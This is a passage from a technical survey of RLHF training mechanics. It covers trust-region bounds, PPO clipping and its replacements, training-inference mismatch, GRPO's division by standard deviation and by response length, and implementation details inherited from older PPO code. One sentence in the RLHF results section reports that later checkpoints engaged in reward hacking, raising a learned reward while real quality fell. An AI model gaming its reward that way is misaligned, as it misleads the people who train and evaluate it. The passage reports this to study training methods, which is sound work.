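The code maximises *L*, called the surrogate objective, usually with an advantage in place of *R*. Its gradient weights each token by $\rho_t$. When π equals μ, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is exactly the policy gradient. As π moves away from μ, *L* corrects for the change in each token's probability given the preceding text, but not for the change in the probability of that preceding text.

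### How far the policy may move

Trust-region theory bounds the error in this approximation. The classical bound, which dates from 2015, contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so it is infinite at the discount factor of 1 that RLHF uses. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for undiscounted responses of up to *T* tokens. It measures the distance between policies by total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

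$$D(h)=\tfrac12\sum_v\big|\pi(v\mid h)-\mu(v\mid h)\big|,\qquad \eta(\pi)-\eta(\mu)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

Here *v* runs over the vocabulary, $D_{\max}$ is the largest value of *D* after any partial response, and ξ is the largest absolute reward. The penalty term grows with the square of the response length because a change at one position can interact with a change at any later position. There are *T*(*T* − 1)/2 such pairs of positions, and each contributes at most $4\xi D_{\max}^2$. An update that raises *L* by more than the penalty term is certain to raise the expected reward.

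This guarantee is very weak for long responses. With *T* = 1,000 and rewards of at most 1, the penalty term stays below 1 only if $D_{\max}$ is below about 0.0007. Qi and colleagues use limits of 0.15 and 0.2 in their experiments. At 0.15, the penalty term for 1,000 tokens is about 45,000, so the bound isn't informative for a reward that can't exceed 1. The bound therefore supports limiting how much probability moves after each partial response, but it doesn't support the size of the limits used in practice.

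Qi and colleagues also prove a second bound, whose penalty term is 4ξ times the expected sum of the divergences over a response. This bound helps when the policy change is concentrated at a few token positions. If the policies differ at only one position in each response, with a divergence of 0.1, the second penalty term is 0.4 and the first is about 20,000. If the divergence is the same at all 1,000 positions, the second term is smaller only when that divergence exceeds about 0.002, by which point both terms are already near 8.

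*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) derives several tighter bounds. For 4,096-token responses with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, while the paper's best bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the policies. The maximum reward is 1, so even these bounds don't guarantee an improvement.

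### How PPO's clipping approximates the limit

Solving the constrained problem directly is too expensive for a large model. PPO instead maximises, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and ε is usually about 0.2. The formula removes a token's gradient in two cases: when the advantage is positive and the ratio already exceeds 1 + ε, and when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1 − ε. It never blocks an update that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

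The connection with the theory is that total variation equals half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over tokens from μ. PPO checks this quantity for one token, the one that μ happened to sample. Qi and colleagues show how misleading a single token can be:

- A token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO blocks any further increase, although only 0.0099 of the probability has moved.
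- A token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO allows the token to fall further, although 0.19 of the probability has moved.

A test of every token in the vocabulary would catch the second change. The lost 0.19 of probability goes to the other tokens, whose combined probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so their ratios average 20. But PPO checks only the tokens that μ samples, and μ samples one of these others only 1% of the time.

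The fixed ratio limit also slows the learning of rare tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that with ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain at most 0.016 before PPO clips it. A common upper limit of 1.28 has no effect on tokens with probabilities above 0.78, because they would need a probability above 1 to reach it.

Rare tokens are often important in reasoning. In a mathematics run by Qi and colleagues, the tokens that clipping most often affected included many numbers and mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait" and "Since". In another run, they removed the ratio limits for tokens that the sampling policy gave a probability below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, but performance later dropped as the policy's outputs lost variety. Removing only the upper limit kept the variety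 but brought little gain.

Clipping doesn't keep the ratio inside its range either. Once a token's ratio is outside, that token has no gradient to bring it back, and updates to other tokens can push it further out.

### Two opposite findings

Ahmadian and colleagues provide the main evidence that RLHF can work without clipping, which took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs. Removing it may have raised the reward slightly, and the reward didn't fall when they also removed the importance ratio and set λ to 1.

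Qi and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. Methods that used importance ratios without limiting the policy's movement collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common in such training. Capping the ratios at 3 to reduce noise made them collapse sooner. Methods that limited the policy's divergence reached nearly perfect scores.

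Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. Starting from the unlimited method, they blocked an update only if the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates met the condition, so very few updates caused the collapse. They suggest that pushing down high-probability tokens damages what the model has learned.

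The two results are compatible, because the samples were much further off-policy in the second setting.

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | 2 | 4 |
| Response length | about 60 tokens or fewer on average (Llama) | up to 8,000 tokens of context |
| Largest $D_{\max}$ that keeps the penalty term below 1 | 0.012 at 60 tokens | 0.00009 at 8,000 tokens |
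| Fixed KL penalty | yes | no |
| Training without a limit | no loss | collapse |

Clipping has little effect when each batch is used for only two updates. If the same program computes both probabilities in the ratio, every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so only the second can trigger clipping. Short responses also have fewer tokens over which small changes can accumulate.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly by varying how often they reused each batch. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping. Training became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch, and most configurations had collapsed by 16. Dividing a fresh batch into as many as 8 updates didn't cause a collapse on its own, but could when combined with 4 passes. Reusing old samples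 therefore does cause instability, and clipping prevents it only when reuse is limited.

A limit isn't always necessary in newer settings. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models without a limit in six settings, and performance dropped in three. In the clearest case, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 25% to 17%. In some of the other settings, training without a limit worked well and PPO's clipping made results worse.

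### Which policy to measure from

When generation and training use different software, the old policy has two sets of probabilities. The generation program can record the probability of each token as it writes it, or the training program can recompute that probability later from the same weights. Write *p* for the recomputed probability. The full ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\frac{\pi}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{\mu}.$$

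The first factor measures how far the updates have moved the policy, and the second measures the mismatch between the programs. Much open-source code limits only the first, so the mismatch can grow without triggering the limit.

When Qi and colleagues took a stable method and measured its limit from the recomputed probabilities instead of the recorded ones, changing nothing else, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. The minimal intervention that blocked 0.5% of updates also failed with this change. This is consistent with the theory, since μ in the bound is the policy that actually produced the samples. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids an extra pass through the model, which saves about 25% of the training compute.

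Measuring from the sampling policy may not be enough. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces generation software whose probabilities exactly match the training software's, and compares it with a standard program in otherwise identical runs. In the first comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard software, but reached 0.753 with the matching software. These runs made only one update per batch, so delay between sampling and updating can't explain the difference.

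The second comparison used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reward stayed near 0.93 with exact software. With standard software, it eventually fell to about 0.4 when the clipping used recorded probabilities, and almost to zero when it used recomputed ones. These runs used PPO's ratio test, so they don't show whether limiting the divergence would have worked better.

No importance ratio can correct a further problem, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out. The weights that work best in the training software may not work best in the generation software, which is the one people use. The paper recommends removing the mismatch at its source with the FP16 number format. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch varies with the size of the updates, and suppresses it by repeatedly halving the learning rate.

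### Replacements for PPO's test

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence PPO, keeps the one-sided structure of clipping but replaces the ratio with an estimate of the divergence. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π − μ|. With a limit of 0.15, the method allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but blocks any further fall of the token that went from 0.99 to 0.80. Most of the large runs used a limit of 0.2, which would let the second token fall slightly further.

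This estimate still depends on which token μ sampled, and it can miss changes among the other tokens. A fuller version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately and groups the rest together. In one RLHF run, the remaining tokens held 0.6% of the probability at the start and about 0.1% after 100 steps, so grouping them loses little information. The two versions performed about equally well on mathematics.

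Several other methods change the test in different ways:

- *BandPO* keeps clipping but calculates a separate ratio range for each token from a single limit on the divergence, so rare tokens get much more room to rise.
- Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, take the new distribution over next tokens and, if it is too far from the old one, replace it with the nearest distribution inside the limit. Unlike clipping, this keeps the gradient. It improved results on mathematics by about 3 to 10 percentage points over clipping.
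- Li, Liu and colleagues discard a whole response if any token exceeds the limit. They argue that blocking individual tokens leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so it can't restore the guarantee. But their rule falls hardest on long responses. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, independently of the others, the rule discards about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.
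- Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty, maximising $\rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2$. For each token, this is highest at PPO's boundary of 1 + ε or 1 − ε, and it pulls the ratio back if it goes further.
- Yao and colleagues multiply that quadratic penalty by the token's old probability, which turns a limit on the ratio into a limit on the probability moved. Their method matched or beat the best alternative, including Divergence PPO, in all six settings.

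*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) criticises Divergence PPO for still using the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy away from μ. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions using one limit for every position in a response.

Most of this evidence comes from maths problems with automatically checked answers, but Qi and colleagues also ran RLHF experiments with a learned reward model. Divergence PPO raised the reward faster than GRPO on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows results for a Qwen3 run after 150 steps, with win rates from AlpacaEval 2.

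| Model | Learned reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| Divergence PPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

By step 450 the learned reward had risen to 70.3 with Divergence PPO and 45.2 with GRPO, but checkpoints after step 150 scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking and therefore chose the step-150 checkpoint, which somewhat inflates the win rates.

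### The moving limit and the fixed KL penalty

RLHF code often contains both a trust region and a KL penalty, which are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. The trust region limits distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so it moves with every batch. The KL penalty in *J* penalises distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. The names add to the confusion because the original PPO paper also proposed a version with a KL penalty towards the previous policy.

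PPO's limit moves with each batch, so it doesn't bound how far the policy can move over the whole of training. If a token's ratio can rise to 1.2 in each batch, its probability can go from 0.001 to about 0.24 in 30 batches. The limit therefore affects the path and speed of training but not which policy is best under *J*. Removing the fixed penalty does change the best policy, even when every sample is fresh.

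Under the four-way test, the importance ratio and some limit on divergence are *conditional* on using samples from another policy. With fresh samples and matching software, all the ratios are 1 and neither has any effect. PPO's specific check, which compares one sampled token's ratio with a fixed range, is an *artefact* because it doesn't follow from the bound. The numerical limits in the newer methods also come from experiments, not from the bound.

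In their RLHF runs, Çağatan and colleagues varied the moving limit and the fixed penalty separately. They trained a Llama-3-8B model with RLOO advantages, using either PPO's clipping or their quadratic penalty, each with and without the KL penalty. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability.

| Moving limit | Fixed KL penalty | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | General ability |
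|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | – | 6.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| clipping | yes | 21.8 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| clipping | no | 22.1 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| quadratic | yes | 20.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| quadratic | no | 22.5 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

Replacing clipping raised the IFEval score by 9 to 10 points, while the KL penalty added 1 to 3. With clipping, responses also grew longer as the reward rose, which explains much of the gap on AlpacaEval. The reward rose more slowly with the quadratic penalty, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less in the same number of steps. These results come from one model with default settings, and a larger β would have given the fixed penalty more effect.

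## Dividing by standard deviation and by response length

The advantages determine which responses become more likely and by how much, while clipping limits how far an update can move the policy. GRPO, like RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of the response.

### How GRPO computes an update

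Take *K* responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ and lengths $T_1,\dots,T_K$ in tokens. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token *t* in response *i*. Every token in a response has the same advantage. With eight responses and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

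| Right answers | Standard deviation | Right / wrong, mean subtracted only | Right / wrong, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |

The baseline identity justifies subtracting the mean, up to a constant factor, but it doesn't justify either division. Both have precedents in older code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that normalising advantages was already common in reinforcement learning, but usually with the standard deviation of a whole batch. A single divisor for the batch has much the same effect as a different learning rate. GRPO's divisor varies from prompt to prompt, so it also changes how much each prompt counts.

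Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source PPO implementations for language models, including trl, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divided the loss by response length, a practice that predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pre-training code, where text fills a context of fixed length and averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same averaging divides each response's loss by a different number.

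### The objective behind the standard deviation

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected gradient for that prompt is then

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the quantity being maximised from the success rate *p* to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) credits this result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 11% increases the new objective by 0.48, while raising it from 45% to 55% increases it by 0.20. Either change increases the old objective by 0.10.

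Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. Bay and Yearick show that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, its update is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. An evenly split group therefore still produces a larger update than a group with seven right answers, but its lead shrinks from 2.3 times to 1.5 times. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the update is zero. This happens often on very easy and very hard prompts, so they gain less weight than the arcsine formula suggests. Averaging the identity over random groups gives the following weights on a small gain in success rate.

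| Current success rate | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 1% or 99% | 2.61 | 10.05 |

Bay and Yearick estimated the practical effect of dividing by the standard deviation using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, they contributed 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it.

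Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation does not change the optimum if the network can solve them all and there is no KL penalty. Otherwise, the division can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts 60% of the time, and a second policy solves one prompt 99% of the time and the other 15%. The first has the higher average success rate, 60% against 57%, but the second scores higher on the arcsine objective.

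With a KL penalty in the loss, the division also changes the effective β to β times the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. In the earlier example with β = 1, the best policy raised the success rate from 50% to 73%. With the division, the success rate rises to about 91% for groups of eight and to 100% in the large-group limit. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation is therefore an *artefact* under the four-way test, although anyone who prefers the arcsine objective could adopt it openly.

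### Random outcomes

The arcsine result assumes that a response is either right or wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when the reward depends on chance, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* when they trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so an honest prediction earned the highest reward on average.

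Suppose an experiment succeeds 80% of the time, and half the responses in a large group predict 80% while the other half predict 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.118 more than the 80% one if the experiment succeeds and 0.693 less if it fails. On average it scores 0.044 less, so training should favour 80%. But all responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both gaps equal to 2. The 90% prediction then scores 2 more in 80% of groups and 2 less in the other 20%, which averages to 1.2 more, so training favours the overconfident prediction.

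Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions, where GRPO learned to predict either 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, gene editing | Accuracy, gene editing |
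|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a benchmark that counts right answers would not have revealed the problem. Clipping didn't cause the problem, since all four methods used clipping on the gene-editing task.

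### Rewards that barely differ

With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33, so the division can at most triple an advantage. Scores from a learned reward model have no such minimum. If four responses score 2.00 and four score 2.01, their normalised advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 10. The reward model's errors may well be larger than 0.01, and then the update mostly reinforces noise. Code usually adds a small constant to the divisor, but this helps only when the spread of the scores is as small as the constant. The effective β on a prompt with such close scores is also tiny, so the KL penalty does little to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

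Prompts with little variation in reward are themselves a problem. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments on agents, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. In the group with the least variance, the reward still produced sizeable gradients, but they carried almost no useful signal. The gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six groups, so it dominated where the reward provided little useful signal. The agents' reasoning then drifted towards templates that did not depend on the input. Training only on the prompts with the most variance made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance.

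### Discarding groups with equal rewards

Many systems discard groups in which every response has the same reward. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would remove 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that advantages in the remaining groups are too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. For example, if a policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and correct answers get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is calculated from the same selected groups, doesn't remove the bias.

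This bias matters less than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. Leaving out groups with equal rewards doesn't change the total update, because they contribute nothing to it. If the code replaces them with other randomly chosen prompts, the whole gradient grows but the balance between prompts stays the same. The balance changes if the code keeps retrying the same prompt until its answers differ. Retrying would multiply the expected update from the 10% prompt by about 1.8.

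Yang and colleagues' remedy uses the training history to give more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains may come from the extra training on hard prompts, whether or not the original estimate was biased.

### The case for a steady update size

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 in every group with unequal rewards, whatever the prompt's difficulty or the scale of the rewards. An engineer can therefore change the reward model without retuning the learning rate for a new range of scores.

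*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a deeper argument based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. An optimiser can safely take larger steps where curvature is low. The paper proves that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Very easy and very hard prompts have rewards that vary little, so they can tolerate larger steps than prompts of medium difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation provides these larger steps.

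Ge and colleagues' theorem gives GRPO a better convergence bound than the plain policy gradient if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation is exactly 0.4 for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct response per prompt, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to normalisation, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with each other. In their runs, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at first but became increasingly correlated.

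They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. By step 300, training accuracy with the division was about 3 percentage points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones than without it, and the gap then narrowed. A single divisor for the whole batch did worse than one per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, results with a divisor per prompt, a divisor per batch and no divisor were all within one standard deviation of each other across three seeds. The theory predicts this, because the few unsolved problems were similar in difficulty, so adapting the step to each one would help little.

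Ge and colleagues also show how to keep the adaptive step without changing the objective. Their variant selects each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the ordinary success rate. This variant stayed slightly ahead in the 7-billion-parameter runs, partly because it stops selecting problems that the model always solves.

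Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, points to another advantage of dividing by the standard deviation. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time, the expected reward changes from *R* to 0.8*R* + 0.1. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation offsets the factor of 0.8. In two runs with such a grader, a 1-billion-parameter model kept 91% and 106% of the improvement it made with a perfect one. But the division may not explain much of this result because, as Hou notes, Adam, the usual optimiser, also cancels any factor common to all gradients.

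### What dividing by length rewards

If one treats the baseline *b* as fixed and leaves out the standard deviation, dividing by length turns the expected update into the policy gradient for a reward of $(R-b)/T$. With *b* = 0.5, this reward takes the following values:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong answer | −0.005 | −0.0005 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones, and short right answers over long ones. The overall effect on length depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but stronger in a related method that clips whole responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and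 wrong responses wrote longer answers than one trained only on right responses.

Under the reward in the table, any right answer still scores higher than any wrong one, but this doesn't guarantee that the success rate will rise. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives a counterexample in which a policy has three possible responses and is right 90% of the time.

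| Response | Length | Probability | $(R-b)/T$ at *b* = 0.9 | Change in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 0.1 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Right, short | 1 | 0.1 | +0.100 | +0.0090 |
| Right, long | 100 | 0.8 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

The last column shows the expected change in each response's logit. The short right answer's reward is so large that it raises the average to 0.0099, which puts the long right answer below average too. Because the ordinary gradient multiplies each change by the response's probability, the long right answer's logit falls more than the wrong answer's. The expected update therefore makes the wrong answer *more* likely. In this example, this happens only if the short answer is at least 33 times shorter than the others.

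This reversal can happen only if lengths vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones. A difference in average length between the two groups isn't enough. The damage can also be temporary. In one of Schwab's simulations, training with the division lost reward at first but later reached a higher reward than training without it.

Schwab also proves that the update is generally not the gradient of any objective, because the baseline changes as the policy changes. Division by length is therefore an *artefact* that we can't repair just by writing down the objective it maximises, as we can with division by the standard deviation. Changing the baseline to weight each reward by 1/*T* would help, because the update would then raise a success rate in which short responses count for more.

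### Other ways to average over tokens

The simplest correction is to divide every response by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Another common choice, used by DAPO, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for the original per-response division in *Balanced Aggregation*. If half the answers in a group are right and average 500 tokens, and the wrong ones average 1,500, equal weight per token gives the wrong answers three quarters of the total weight. Dividing by each response's length gives right and wrong answers equal weight. However, the policy gradient adds up one term per token, so this imbalance is part of the correct gradient. The argument for per-response division is therefore about stability, and the relevant evidence is training results.

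They compared the two averages with a compromise that averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each group's average by its number of responses. All three versions still divided by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Per response | Per token | Compromise |
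|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Neither standard average performs consistently better. Their peak scores during training never differed by more than 1.4 points, so a large part of the difference comes from how much each run's score fell after its peak.

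Variation in response length may explain some of the mixed results. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that per-response division made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. Training was stable for a model already trained on another model's long reasoning, whose answers were more uniform in length.

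### Training without either division

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO and named the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant instead of by response length, and its advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, then tested on five sets of mathematics problems. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The loss function may therefore explain some of the growth in answer length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning.

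Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (43.3%), a strong result for its size in early 2025. They also chose particular training questions and a particular prompt format, so the score doesn't show how much removing the divisions contributed.

Hou's ablation found little effect on accuracy. He trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K for 80 steps, with groups of eight, and tested it on 1,024 held-out questions. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, against 0.526 for one run of standard GRPO. These leads are about 3 and 18 questions. Two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.002 to 0.018, so the result is consistent with no difference.

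The experiment was a weak test of division by length in particular. In a longer run of standard GRPO on the same task, the average response grew only from 106 or 107 tokens to between 126 and 136. Reasoning models that write thousands of tokens have far more room to learn long wrong answers.

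## Details carried over from the 2019 and 2020 code

GRPO's two divisions have precedents in older code, and so do many smaller parts of RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues took their PPO implementation from OpenAI's public Baselines repository. OpenAI had written that code for games and simulated robots, and it included details that were not part of the published algorithm.

### Additions to PPO in robot control

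*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine additions in that repository's PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions. They include rescaled rewards, clipping for the critic, a special way of initialising the networks and a learning rate that declines during training. The corresponding code for PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), lacked these additions.

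They then trained simulated robots using both algorithms, with and without the additions. The table gives average rewards, each from at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO wins easily in the usual comparison, which is between the first and last rows. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO's lead on Hopper falls from 470 points to 47, and TRPO beats it on Humanoid.

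PPO without clipping, but with the best additions a search found, scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831. It scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping and no additions, but well below full PPO on Walker2d.

Engstrom and colleagues had only enough computing power to test four of the additions separately. They list reward scaling, initialisation and the declining learning rate among the additions that mattered, but not clipping for the critic.

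The additions also affected how far the policy moved. Clipping can't limit the first update on a batch, so the size of that update depends on the optimiser. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded PPO's limit with or without the additions.

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, and some of the additions, such as normalising the robot's observations, have no counterpart in a language model. The results are a good reason to check each inherited detail, but they can't show which details matter in RLHF.

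### Two reproductions of OpenAI's code

In 2023, Huang and colleagues rewrote Ziegler and colleagues' code for modern software and matched its learning curves almost exactly on the tasks of continuing text in a given style. They didn't try to fully reproduce the summarisation results, because training was slow and brittle.

Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation system trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, with four random seeds per size. It used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

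Two of the runs with the smallest models were the over-optimised ones described earlier, so copying the recipe closely did not protect against a weak reward model.

The reproductions show that code with all these details can work, but not that each detail is necessary. The 2024 paper lists 25 details, and its PPO ablation tests only one of them, reward whitening. For most of the others, any argument that they are necessary has to come from theory.

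The 2023 work also uncovered a difference between software libraries. The Adam optimiser divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. PyTorch's version in effect multiplies that constant by $\sqrt{1-b^t}$, where *t* counts updates and *b* is usually 0.999, so at the first update it is only about 3% of its stated value. The TensorFlow version that OpenAI used applies the full constant from the start. With identical settings, PyTorch therefore makes larger updates early on. Huang and colleagues measured the effect after two epochs of training:

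| | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest importance ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The original GPT-2 reached roughly the same final performance with either formula. In the larger GPT-2 XL, KL divergence rose sharply early in training with PyTorch's formula, up to 17.5 in one run. Neither formula follows from *J*, and copying a setting from one library to the other can unintentionally change training.

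### Dropout and sampling temperature

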